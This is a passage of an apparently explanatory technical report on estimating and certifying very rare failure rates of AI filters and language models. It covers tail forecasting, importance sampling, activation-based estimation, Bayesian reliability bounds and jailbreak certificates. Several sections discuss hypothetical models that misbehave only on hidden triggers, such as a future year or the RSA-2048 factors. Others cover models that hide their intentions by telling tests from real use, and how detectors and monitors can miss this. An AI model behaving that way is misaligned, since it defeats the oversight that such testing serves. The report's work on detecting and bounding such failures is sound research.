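The reference estimates, which come from 10,000 ordinary samples per request, are weak for rare failures. If a request has a one in 10,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, 10,000 samples will contain no harmful answer 37% of the time, and the main comparison leaves out requests for which this happened. Among the remaining runs, the ordinary estimate would be about 58% too high on average. If the chance were one in 100,000, it would be at least ten times too high. The savings are therefore well supported for more common failures, but 10,000 samples can't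 check an estimate as low as five in a trillion, which is one of the paper's examples.

The method also needs the model's weights and relies on a language-model judge, whose false alarms can outnumber real failures when failures are this rare. If the original model has a kind of failure that the unsafe copy hardly ever produces, the estimate will usually leave it out but still look precise.

Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each request 25 times without attempting a jailbreak. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated risk on Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in eight million to 28% under the worst rewording. A measured elicitation probability therefore applies only to the exact wording tested.

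They then used estimates for 30% of these rewordings to predict how likely the other 70% were to include a very risky one, and the predictions matched well. This was easier than forecasting a deployment because the second group was only 2.3 times as large and, since the split was random, presumably contained many rewordings of the same requests. The researchers also used the observed distribution directly, without fitting a tail, so the test provides little evidence about extrapolation. Combining their estimates with the line fit is a sensible next step, and Dorman and colleagues suggest something similar for their own method.

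### What breaks a forecast

The line fit assumes that the tail stays straight up to the deployment size and that the evaluation set includes the kinds of query that will cause the worst results, as Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) state in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that the answer began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst result among 2,050 others, and the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

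That is a poor result for an eightfold extrapolation. Jones and colleagues tested deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the evaluation set, and they expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. But a billion queries is a million times more than 1,000, and the results on toxic prompts are a good reason not to trust the line that far without further evidence.

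Schwarzer and Niekum trace the forecast error to three sources. Chance variation in the ten highest scores pushes the forecast up on average, which fits the finding that only 34% of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low. A curved tail can push it either way. A kind of query missing from the set pushes it down, sometimes by a lot. If one query in 50,000 belongs to a new and much riskier kind, a set of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing none, while 500 million deployment queries will contain about 10,000. If the other queries' scores carry no information about the new kind, no curve fitted to those scores can reveal it.

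Schwarzer and Niekum reduce the forecast error by fine-tuning the model until its tail follows the line. The squared error fell by a factor of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, but only by a factor of about three in a typical case on the toxic prompts. This training can prepare a model only for kinds of query that someone has already collected.

Jones and colleagues also assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so drift in ordinary use can make a forecast outdated. An adaptive attacker changes the distribution deliberately, using each answer to choose the next query. A tester can still use the forecast against a fixed attack program, by running the program on 1,000 queries and predicting its best result in 100,000, but the forecast gives no bound for a person who learns from failed attempts. Webb and colleagues similarly warn that splitting can miss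 failures that ordinary inputs almost never reach, and that the nearest failure may matter more than how common failures are when an effective adversary chooses the inputs.

### Adapting the methods to a learned evaluator

None of these papers forecasts the misses of a filter or reward model, so the adaptations below are reasoned but untested. The main obstacle is that many evaluators are deterministic. They always give the same output the same score, so an output's elicitation probability is either 0 or 1, and there are no near misses to extrapolate from. But the original method can apply directly to a language-model judge that samples its verdicts.

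For a deterministic filter, the distance between the score and the threshold can replace the elicitation probability. One of Schwarzer and Niekum's tests gives this some support, because it applied the line fit to a quantity that isn't a probability, an agent's expected shortfall in a simple grid world. The tester would collect outputs known to be bad, convert the filter's scores to log-odds, and fit a line to the ten that came closest to passing. Suppose 1% of bad outputs score below log-odds of 2, 0.1% score below 0, and the threshold is at −4, or a score of about 0.018. Each drop of 2 cuts the share tenfold, so the forecast false negative rate is one in 100,000. If 1% of all outputs are bad, the residual failure rate is one in 10 million.

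The forecast needs a random sample of bad outputs, which are hard to find, and very accurate labels. Harmless outputs that graders mislabelled as bad will tend to have the lowest scores, so they will be overrepresented among the ten points used to fit the line. Experts should recheck those ten labels before anyone fits it. The tester should also try several transformations of the score, because a tail that is straight in log-odds will curve under another transformation, which will change the forecast.

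Another option is to use the randomness of the language model that the filter screens. For a prompt $u$ and a sampled response $y$, define

$$r(u)=P_{y\sim M(u)}\bigl(b(u,y)=1\text{ and }s(u,y)\le\tau\bigr)$$

This is the probability that the prompt leads to a bad response that gets past the filter. Its average over ordinary prompts is the residual failure rate $p$ for one response per prompt. Both the line fit and importance sampling then apply with little change. The forecast holds only for that language model and filter, so using a new language model with the same filter requires a new forecast. This is a serious limitation for reward models, because training keeps changing the model whose outputs they score.

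Splitting suits a deterministic score best, since Webb and colleagues designed their version for one. But an evaluator fails only if the output is also truly bad, which has to be checked after each of the 80 million steps. That is too many for people to check, and an automated grader will make mistakes. As the levels require lower filter scores, more of the surviving texts will be harmless ones that the grader wrongly calls bad. People can check a sample of the small final collection, and the tester should multiply the estimate by the share they confirm as bad.

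## Estimating rare failures from the network's internals

Splitting and importance sampling have to reach actual failures, and the line fit needs near misses. If a failure is so well hidden that no search comes near it, these methods will usually put its probability at or near zero. The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate that probability by analysing the network's computation, without finding an input that makes it fail.

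### Why avoid the search

RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody has found. Suppose a model behaves well on every input except one that contains those two primes. The model can check them by multiplication, but no tester can write that input today. Red-teaming would therefore miss the failure, and adversarial training would have no example of it to train on. But the check is in the model's weights, where an analysis might detect it.

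Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center describes a model that behaves normally until its input shows that the year is 2032 (*Low probability estimation*, 2025). Testers can change the dates on newspaper articles, but a capable model may notice other details that don't fit. Hilton suggests randomising whatever the testers can't fake, such as the president's name. The resulting distribution might then include some convincing articles, even if the testers never draw one.

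The analyst estimates such a small probability by looking for structure in the network that lets them break the rare event into more common ones. In an example from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once. Each holds on one input in a million, and the analyst finds from the network's structure that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$. Measuring the three rates takes roughly 3 million samples, while waiting for a catastrophe would take about $10^{18}$.

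The Alignment Research Center treats the model and the catastrophe detector that checks its outputs as one network, so the estimated probability depends on both. If the model produces a catastrophe on one input in a billion and the detector recognises one catastrophe in a hundred, even a perfect estimate will be one in 100 billion, plus the rate of false alarms. A detector that missed more catastrophes would lower the estimate without making the model safer.

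The Center's default plan is to build the detector from a weaker, trusted model. This model would get extra time, could question the stronger model about its proposed action, and could run experiments to check the answers. This detector would probably be too slow to use on every output, so an estimate would be useful.

The detector doesn't have to be very sensitive, because a model that deliberately hides its intentions will sometimes mistake a test for real use, and so should trigger the detector more often than a harmless model would. But a dangerous model will look harmless if the detector can never recognise certain catastrophes and the model can tell which ones. The comparison also fails if false alarms are more common than the dangerous model's mistakes.

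### The single-token experiment

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this idea on a problem small enough to have known answers, using language models with one, two and four layers. A language model gives every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and these models always output the token with the highest logit. The "catastrophe" was the model outputting a particular target token, which could be detected without error.

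The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, including random hexadecimal strings, English words and fragments of Python code. Wu and Hilton drew each token in an input independently, so the English inputs were strings of unrelated words. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution to measure how often it output each token. They chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

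Each estimation method could run the model about 65,000 times per distribution or target. With that many runs, plain sampling would usually produce no examples of even the most common targets. Wu and Hilton developed the methods on four of the distributions and finalised them before testing them on the other four, which gave similar results.

### Two searches over inputs

Two of the methods apply importance sampling to inputs rather than to a model's answers. They draw inputs from a distribution $q$ that favours the target and weight each one by $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p$ is the original distribution.

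Suppose an input has two words, each drawn evenly from a list of 1,000, and the model outputs the target only after "oak leaf". The true probability is one in a million. Now raise the chance of "oak" in first place and "leaf" in second place to 10% each. The pair will appear in about 100 of 10,000 samples, each with a weight of

$$\frac{0.001\times0.001}{0.1\times0.1}=\frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

The estimate is $(100/10{,}000)\times(1/10{,}000)$, or one in a million, which is correct.

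If "pine cone" also triggers the target, the true probability is two in a million. The new distribution makes this pair slightly rarer, so 10,000 samples have less than a 1% chance of including it. Nearly every run will therefore give an estimate of about half the true value. The few runs that include the pair will give estimates that are far too high, and these bring the average over many runs to the correct value.

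The first method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), changes the probabilities at each position separately. It uses the model's gradients to estimate how much each possible token at position $i$ would raise the target's logit on average. Calling this average effect $g_i(x_i)$, the new probabilities are

$$q_i(x_i)\propto p_i(x_i)\,e^{g_i(x_i)/T}$$

Lowering the temperature $T$ concentrates the samples on the most promising tokens but moves them further from the original distribution. The method draws 256 batches of 256 inputs, updates the gradients after each batch, and averages the estimates across batches. It can miss targets that depend on combinations of input tokens, such as a token that the model outputs only when the last two input tokens match.

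Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) allows for combinations by weighting whole inputs according to the target's logit $\ell_t(x)$:

$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{\ell_t(x)/T}$$

There is no simple way to draw from this distribution directly, so the method takes a random walk through possible inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and applies the Metropolis–Hastings rule so that the inputs it visits eventually follow $q$. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposals from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a jailbreak attack. Other attacks could also be adapted for estimation if the tester can calculate how likely the attack was to produce each input.

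### Two estimates from activations

The other two methods run the model on ordinary inputs and extrapolate from its activations. The simpler one, Gaussian Logit Difference, records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on each input. It then fits a normal distribution to these gaps, using their mean and standard deviation, to estimate how often the target's logit would be the highest.

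Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) makes more use of the samples:

1. Run the model on $n$ random inputs and record the activations just before the model converts them into logits.
2. Transform the activations so that every direction has the same variance and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated. This is called whitening.
3. Find the shortest vector in the whitened space that would make the model output the target. Call its direction $d$.
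4. Split each whitened activation $u_i$ into a part $a_i$ along $d$ and a remainder $b_i$, so that $u_i=a_i+b_i$.
5. Combine every $a_i$ with every $b_j$, which gives $n^2$ artificial activations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target.

With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations. The method doesn't need to check them one by one, because the values of $a$ that work with a given $b$ form a single interval. After sorting the $a_i$, a computer can quickly count how many fall inside that interval.

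How much this helps depends on whether both parts contribute to the target. In Wu and Hilton's example with Gaussian variables, where the target has a probability of one in a billion, QLD would need around 32,000 samples if $a$ and $b$ contributed equally, and 100,000 if $b$ mattered twice as much as $a$. If only $a$ mattered, it would need a billion, as many as plain sampling.

The method assumes that $a$ and $b$ are independent, but whitening guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. Suppose the target requires both parts to be unusually large, and each part is that large on one input in 10,000. Under independence, both are large on one input in 100 million. If a tenth of the inputs with a large $a$ also have a large $b$, the true rate is one in 100,000, a thousand times higher. The overall correlation could still be zero, because a negative relationship on ordinary inputs could offset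 the positive one at the extremes. When Wu and Hilton ran QLD with many more samples, its results improved but levelled off short of importance sampling's, so the independence assumption was evidently limiting it.

### Which methods came closest

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate $\hat p$ against the true probability $p$ with the Itakura–Saito loss:

$$L=\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1$$

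The loss depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true probability, so an event with a probability of one in a billion counts as much as one with a probability of one in 100,000. A tenfold underestimate gives a loss of 6.7, a tenfold overestimate gives 1.4, and an estimate of zero gives an infinite loss. Because several methods often returned zero, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve, $a\hat p^{\,c}+b$, before scoring them. They tested each token with a curve fitted to the other tokens.

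| Average loss (lower is better) | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both input searches beat both activation methods on average. By a second measure, squared error in logarithms, typical estimates on the four-layer model are off by a factor of about 5 for MHIS, 9 for QLD and 14 for guessing the same number every time. These figures understate the error to expect from all the methods in practice, because the fitted curves rely on true probabilities that nobody would have.

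The averages also hide large differences between distributions. On Spanish text, QLD beat MHIS at all three model sizes. QLD's advantage over the constant guess shrank by about 40% between one layer and four, which is more worrying for the Center's approach. MHIS held steady with depth, but ITGIS also got worse, probably because deeper models depend more on combinations of tokens.

Importance sampling's lead may be even larger than measured. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* acknowledges that more advanced sampling methods exist, but the researchers didn't try them because they were more interested in activation methods.

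They have two reasons for this preference. First, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that gives a particular 256-bit hash is practically impossible, but treating the hash as random immediately gives a sensible estimate of $2^{-256}$ for its probability. Second, training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training on the failures that the sampling found. Lowering an estimate based on activations could also reduce failures that no search has found.

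### Splitting, zeros and the cost of an underestimate

Parulekar and Liu test another method on the same benchmark. They fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the whitened activations, then apply multilevel splitting to activations drawn from it, which avoids both the search over text and QLD's recombination. The algorithm scores each activation by the gap between the target's logit and the highest other logit, and it biases its random steps towards regions where the fitted distribution is denser.

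This method returned fewer estimates of zero than the input searches did. But it can reach activations that no text would produce, and the fitted distribution still relies on the assumption that the whitened coordinates are independent. On hexadecimal strings, some estimates were far too low, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to a poor fit in the tails.

They also replaced the loss function, so that they could score estimates of zero without first adjusting them. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, their Shifted-Power Bregman loss is

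$$L=p^{\alpha-2-\gamma}\int_p^{\hat p}(t-p)(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

The small shift $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when $\hat p=0$, and $\gamma$ can give extra weight to the rarest events. The main choice is $\alpha$, which sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. With $\varepsilon=\gamma=0$, a tenfold error in either direction gives a loss of 2.96 at $\alpha=1.5$. At $\alpha=2$ the loss is the Itakura–Saito loss, which is nearly five times as large for a tenfold underestimate as for a tenfold overestimate. For any $\alpha$, the expected loss is lowest when the estimate equals the true probability, so the loss is a proper scoring rule.

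With $\alpha=1.5$, activation-space splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With $\alpha=2$, QLD did better than splitting. QLD's estimates tend to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens, which helps its score when underestimates are penalized heavily. Splitting has less bias, but its errors vary more from token to token.

The input searches ranked first in Wu and Hilton's comparison, and the treatment of zeros probably explains much of the difference. With the shift that Parulekar and Liu used at $\alpha=1.5$, estimating zero for an event with a probability of one in 10 million gives a penalty of about 330, over 100 times the penalty for a tenfold error, so a few zeros can dominate an average. They report that the rankings stayed the same when they varied the shift across four orders of magnitude.

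The benchmark's reference probabilities are also uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so its measured probability has a standard error of nearly 50%, which is still small compared with the methods' errors.

A developer deciding whether to release a system should usually penalise underestimates heavily, which favours QLD here. A method with less bias is safer for comparing two versions of a filter, because overestimating their failure rates by different amounts could reverse their ranking.

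### Matching random sampling

The Center's current research aims to compete with sampling in general, rather than only on rare events. Alignment Research Center proposes that for any type of network there is an algorithm $G$ that can estimate the average output $\mu$ from the network's weights and an explanation of its structure. If the output has variance $\sigma^2$, the goal is

$$E\bigl[(G-\mu)^2\bigr]\le\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

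in about the time it takes to run the network $n$ times. The right-hand side is the squared error to expect from $n$ random samples. To stop the explanation from simply stating the answer, the full version has the algorithm answer many randomly chosen questions about the network and averages its error over them.

The estimate must also be "mechanistic", a term the Center doesn't define formally. Suppose the algorithm tries 100 inputs and the network outputs 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate an average close to 1. A mechanistic method can use those results only for the 100 inputs themselves, unless the explanation gives a reason to expect the same output from the rest. The explanation would be in a formal language and could be as large as the network, and people might not be able to understand it. The Center hopes to build it alongside the network during training, using a similar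 amount of compute.

Matching sampling is a weak requirement when failures are rare. If the output is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, $\sigma^2$ is almost equal to the failure probability $p$. An algorithm that always returned zero would have a squared error of $p^2$, so it would meet the accuracy goal whenever $p$ was below about $1/n$. The practical value therefore depends on the hope that an algorithm able to match sampling on every network would do far better on trained ones because they have more structure to exploit.

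In 2025 the Center reported an algorithm that is competitive with sampling for estimating how often a random point satisfies a set of random linear conditions. The Center also had experimental evidence and a proof sketch for random multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks without the attention layers of a language model. The algorithm passes summary statistics of the activations (means, variances, covariances and their higher-order generalizations, called cumulants) from one layer to the next. For two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained, the Center reported substantial progress but no complete solution.

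Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 paper by Wilson Wu, Victor Lecomte and colleagues in which methods of this kind can outperform sampling on wide random networks, including for some rare events. This is real mathematical progress, but random networks are untrained, and the failures that worry developers come from what a network has learned.

Any method that summarises a trained network one layer at a time can fail. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the second computes the same function again and checks that the two answers agree, which they always do. A layer-by-layer method that doesn't retain how the first answer was computed will treat the answers as independent coin flips and estimate a 50% chance that they agree. The Center concludes that an estimator has to model all the layers together.

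### Objections and replies

A general objection from complexity theory is that accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary program is at least NP-hard, and so almost certainly infeasible in the worst case. The Center replies that it doesn't need accurate estimates for arbitrary programs. For example, a model might misbehave whenever its input solves a certain logic puzzle. If the puzzle was random, the average fraction of inputs that solve a random puzzle is a reasonable estimate of how often the model misbehaves. If training selected the puzzle because it has many solutions, an estimator could also use the information that training used to select it.

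A former researcher at the Center is pessimistic about this approach. One objection in the post *Low Probability Estimation* is that some of the relevant structure is in the distribution of prompts, outside the network. Suppose a model misbehaves only on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties were independent, all three would occur together in about 8 of every trillion prompts. But if a tenth of extremely unkind prompts also have the other two properties, the rate is one in 50,000, which is 2.5 million times higher. Analyzing the model alone cannot determine which rate is correct.

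According to the post, the Center accepts this and says its estimates need only be as good as what the model itself "knows" about such correlations. The author replies that a model probably has no information about how often users will trigger its odd failures, so the estimates would do little to predict them. After a year at the Center, the author still couldn't explain what this standard means. If it means extracting a scheming model's own estimate of when it will have an opportunity to act, that is a different and older problem, which the Center calls eliciting latent knowledge.

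The RSA-2048 example is also a problem for the Center's method. A tester who fills in random 1,024-bit numbers has less than one chance in $10^{300}$ of including a correct factor, so even a perfect estimate would be too small for training against it to have a noticeable effect. The Center acknowledges this and wants to allow distributions that nobody can sample from. Hilton gives the example of specifying "all inputs that hash to a long string of zeros" without being able to produce one. For RSA-2048, a tester could similarly specify inputs that contain the correct factors. This is a good answer, but the tester has to think of the trigger first and needs an estimator that can handle such a distribution.

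The post also expresses doubt that the estimates could work for realistic behaviour. Its test case is to estimate the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, writes at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in a huge number of unlikely ways, and it is hard to see how any method could add them all up. The author is more hopeful about using much simpler estimates as a training signal, where the number only has to fall when the model improves. This would still require an estimate that training can't lower by exploiting the estimate's errors.

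### From single tokens to a filter

The experiments so far cover single tokens and models of one to four layers. Learned evaluators are often large networks that judge long texts, and no formula defines what makes a text bad. Wu and Hilton suggest using another model to define such events, for example by asking GPT-4 whether code is buggy. The recipe company could likewise define a miss as a recipe that a grader model labels bad and the filter accepts. The estimate would then include the grader's mistakes.

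QLD works with any inputs that a tester can sample, so the company could run it on real traffic. But many filters and reward models calculate their score as a single weighted sum of the last layer's activations. Whether this score falls below the threshold then depends only on the part along the direction $d$ in step 3, so recombining the parts would give the same answer as plain sampling.

The company could instead treat the grader's verdict and the filter's verdict as the two parts. Graders find that 1% of recipes are bad, and the filter accepts 97% of all exchanges, so if the two verdicts were independent, there would be about 970 misses per 100,000. The measured number is 10, because the filter has learned to recognise most bad recipes. A useful estimate would have to account for that learning and for the cases where it fails, and none of these methods has yet done this for a trained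 evaluator. A good first test would use a small filter and a small grader with a joint miss rate of around one in a million, because the estimate could then be checked against a few hundred million ordinary samples.

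## Certifying a failure rate that testing cannot observe

A few hundred million samples can check a claim of one failure in a million, but not a claim of one in a billion. Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a program that must have at most a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A program that just met this requirement would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

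They also ruled out a shortcut, similar to adversarial training, in which engineers fix each bug they find and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six successive bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet its target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate by statistical testing.

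A filter is easier to test than flight software in one way, because it judges separate outputs and a developer can run it on billions of them in parallel. But Butler and Finelli point out that a tester must also determine whether each answer was right. For a filter, this is the expensive part. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a billion takes 3 billion trials without a failure, and labeling them at Redwood's 33 cents each would cost about $1 billion.

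### An even chance of lasting as long again

Suppose a tester knows nothing about the failure rate $p$ beforehand and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This is a uniform prior. After $n$ trials without a failure, the chance that the next $m$ trials also produce none is

$$\frac{\int_0^1(1-p)^{n+m}\,dp}{\int_0^1(1-p)^{n}\,dp}=\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

When $m=n$, this probability is barely more than one half. After a million clean exchanges, a filter has about an even chance of handling the next million without a failure, and only a 0.2% chance of handling the next 500 million without one. To be 95% sure of a billion clean outputs, the company would first need 19 billion clean trials.

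The result depends heavily on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for someone with no information, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. With the same test results, it raises the chance of going as long again without a failure from 50% to 71%.

### What prior evidence can add

Evidence rarely justifies a complete prior, but it may justify a partial one, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out. Conservative Bayesian inference starts from the partial belief and looks for the least favourable prior that fits it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to self-driving cars. The assessor states a probability $\theta$ that the failure rate is at most some engineering goal $\varepsilon$, and wants to claim that the rate is at most a looser bound $b$. After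 $n$ clean trials, the least favourable prior puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $b$. Confidence in the claim is then

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

Setting this equal to a required confidence $c$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n\approx\frac{1}{b-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}$$

With a classical test, an assessor needs 275 million miles without a death to claim with 95% confidence that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million, while one who is 10% confident of this needs 476 million.

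The table applies the same formula to a filter. The engineering goal is one miss in 10 million, and the company wants 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most one in a million.

| Prior confidence that the filter meets its goal | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 90% | 830,000 |
| 95% | None |

If its prior confidence were 95%, the company could make its claim without testing, because the claim would only restate its prior belief. No number of failure-free trials can support a bound below the goal, because the company hasn't stated any belief about how far below the goal the rate might be.

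If the filter misses once during the test, a strong prior can also lead to more trials than a classical test would need. Suppose the company has 90% prior confidence that the filter meets its goal and assumes that no filter can do better than one miss in a billion. A single miss raises the number of trials required from 830,000 to about 7.7 million, while a classical test that allows one miss takes 4.7 million. In the least favourable case, a filter that meets its goal misses so rarely that a single miss is strong evidence that the filter does not meet it.

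Prior belief matters even more when deployment is much larger than the test. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the lowest chance of future failure-free operation that is consistent with an assessor's beliefs. Suppose the company is 90% confident that its filter's miss rate is practically zero, and then sees a million clean trials. By their formula, the chance of another million clean outputs is at least 97%, but for 500 million the lower bound falls to 90.1%, which is 0.1 percentage points above the company's initial confidence.

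The least favourable prior also depends on the question. Zhao, Salako and colleagues warn that reusing the least favourable prior for one question to answer another gives an overly optimistic answer. All these calculations also assume independent trials, and Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which small departures from independence changed the results significantly.

For ordinary safety software, Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest basing prior confidence on the fraction of similar systems with similar evidence that turned out to be sound. With $m=1$, the uniform-prior formula gives $(n+1)/(n+2)$, so if eight out of eight neural filters were sound, we could have 90% confidence in the ninth. But showing that each of those eight missed at most one output in 10 million would take about 30 million graded trials per filter, with no misses. The company would therefore need far more testing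 to establish the prior than it would avoid by using it.

Their other, more practical suggestion is to give a car a simple safety subsystem that uses no machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The recipe company could add a plain program that rejects any recipe whose ingredient list names a nut. Engineers could check that program line by line, but they could not prove that its list of terms includes every nut product, such as marzipan or praline, and every regional name for a nut. The program would support strong confidence about recipes with explicit ingredients and very little about the rest. Such a rule would help even less with a filter for dangerous biology questions, which have no ingredient list.

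### Certificates for small changes

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed for image classifiers in 2019, adds random noise to an input many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Let the noise be Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the most common answer has a probability of at least $\underline{p_A}$, and every other answer has a probability of at most $\overline{p_B}$, the result cannot change while the input moves by less than

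$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})-\Phi^{-1}(\overline{p_B})\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a point on the normal curve, and $R$ is a straight-line distance. With $\sigma=0.5$ and probabilities of 99% and 1%, the radius is 1.16. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values between 0 and 1. The certificate covers a complete change to one of these values, or a change of 0.003 to all of them, which is less than one step on the usual 256-step scale.

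The two probabilities come from sampling, so the method still involves a test. If every noisy copy gets the same label, 1,000 copies support a radius of about 1.2 at 99.9% confidence, and 100,000 support only 1.9. Certificates typically need tens to hundreds of thousands of copies per input, which *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes as impractical for large models. The paper proposes rules for predicting how the radius grows with the number of copies. A model that writes text also needs another classifier to sort its answers into categories that can be counted as votes, and the certificate then depends on that classifier.

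Faint noise cannot be added to words, so in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) hide words instead. Their method leaves the system's own instructions intact, randomly keeps $k$ of the $N$ tokens in the user's text, and takes a majority vote over many such samples. A smaller $k$ makes each sample less likely to include the attacker's edits but harder to classify, so they also train the model on texts with missing tokens.

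An attacker who edits $r$ tokens can affect only the samples that include at least one of them. The chance that a sample includes none is

$$h(r)=\binom{N-r}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

In the worst case, every affected vote moves from the leading answer to its rival. The result is therefore safe if

$$\underline{p_A}-\overline{p_B}>2\,(1-h(r))$$

With 100 tokens, samples of 10 and a vote of at least 95% to 5%, this certifies up to 5 edits. The printed rule in Cheng and colleagues' paper has $1-2h(r)$ on the right-hand side, which would certify 24 edits. But after 24 edits, about 94% of samples would contain an edited token, and an attacker who controls that many votes can change the result, so the printed rule can't be a valid guarantee. Cheng and colleagues also measured a drop in the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama 3, from 84.2% to 1.2%, and that result doesn't depend on the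 rule.

Other recent certificates cover similarly narrow changes. *CluCERT* (2025) generates its noisy copies by swapping in synonyms, and computes the radius on a filtered version of the input. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) covers attacks that append a string of characters to a prompt. It analyses SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly alters characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote. The certificate assumes that once at least $k$ characters of the string have changed, the attack works with probability at most $\varepsilon$. If the attack had an independent 10% chance of working on each of 11 copies, it would work on a majority of them about 0.03% of the time. But someone has to measure the 10%, and a new attack may be more likely to work after its characters are changed.

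### Following bounds through a network

Bound propagation replaces sampling with arithmetic. It starts with a range for every input value and calculates a range for each value in the next layer, then repeats this up to the output. If input $x_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, a weighted sum of the inputs can be no lower than

$$\sum_i\min(w_i l_i,\;w_i u_i)+b$$

where $w_i$ are the weights and $b$ is a constant. If the lowest possible score for a set of bad inputs is still above the threshold, the filter provably rejects them all.

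The bounds always contain the true output but are often far too wide. Suppose $x$ lies between −1 and 1, the first layer copies it into two units, and the second layer subtracts one unit from the other. The output is always 0, but the method treats the two units as if they varied independently and gives a range from −2 to 2. More refined versions track some of the relationships between units, but Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, still consider the bounds too loose to be useful after the attention layers of a language model, while exact solvers take too long on networks of that depth.

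Kezins and colleagues therefore certify only a classifier's last layer, where the formula above is exact. They trained three toxicity filters, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and recorded the numbers entering the last layer for 10,000 toxic texts. They then drew boxes around these points and checked whether each filter would reject everything inside. No box passed. The single large box was certain to fail because it contained the points used to draw it, and each filter had scored some of those texts at 0.07 or lower, below its threshold. For that box, the proof confirmed misses that ordinary testing had already found.

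They also fitted Gaussian distributions to the points and calculated what share of each distribution the filter would reject. At a threshold that balanced the two kinds of error, the shares were 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. A stricter threshold raised BERT's share to 100% but also rejected 59 of 100 harmless test texts. Llama had by far the best ordinary test results, catching all 100 toxic texts and rejecting only 3 harmless ones, yet its certified share was lower than GPT-2's. The calculation is exact for the fitted distribution, but real toxic texts may not follow that distribution, and for Llama the fit ignored correlations between the numbers. These shares are far too low to support a claim of one miss in a million.

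### Why small changes don't cover free text

Suppose a model uses 100,000 different tokens. A certificate for 5 edits to a 100-token prompt covers roughly $10^{33}$ of the $10^{500}$ possible prompts of that length. A prompt written from scratch, whether by an attacker or an ordinary user, will almost certainly be outside the certified set.

Certificates around tested prompts are therefore of little help in estimating the residual failure rate. A developer could measure the share of random inputs that are both classified correctly and certified, but that would be another sampling estimate with the usual limits.

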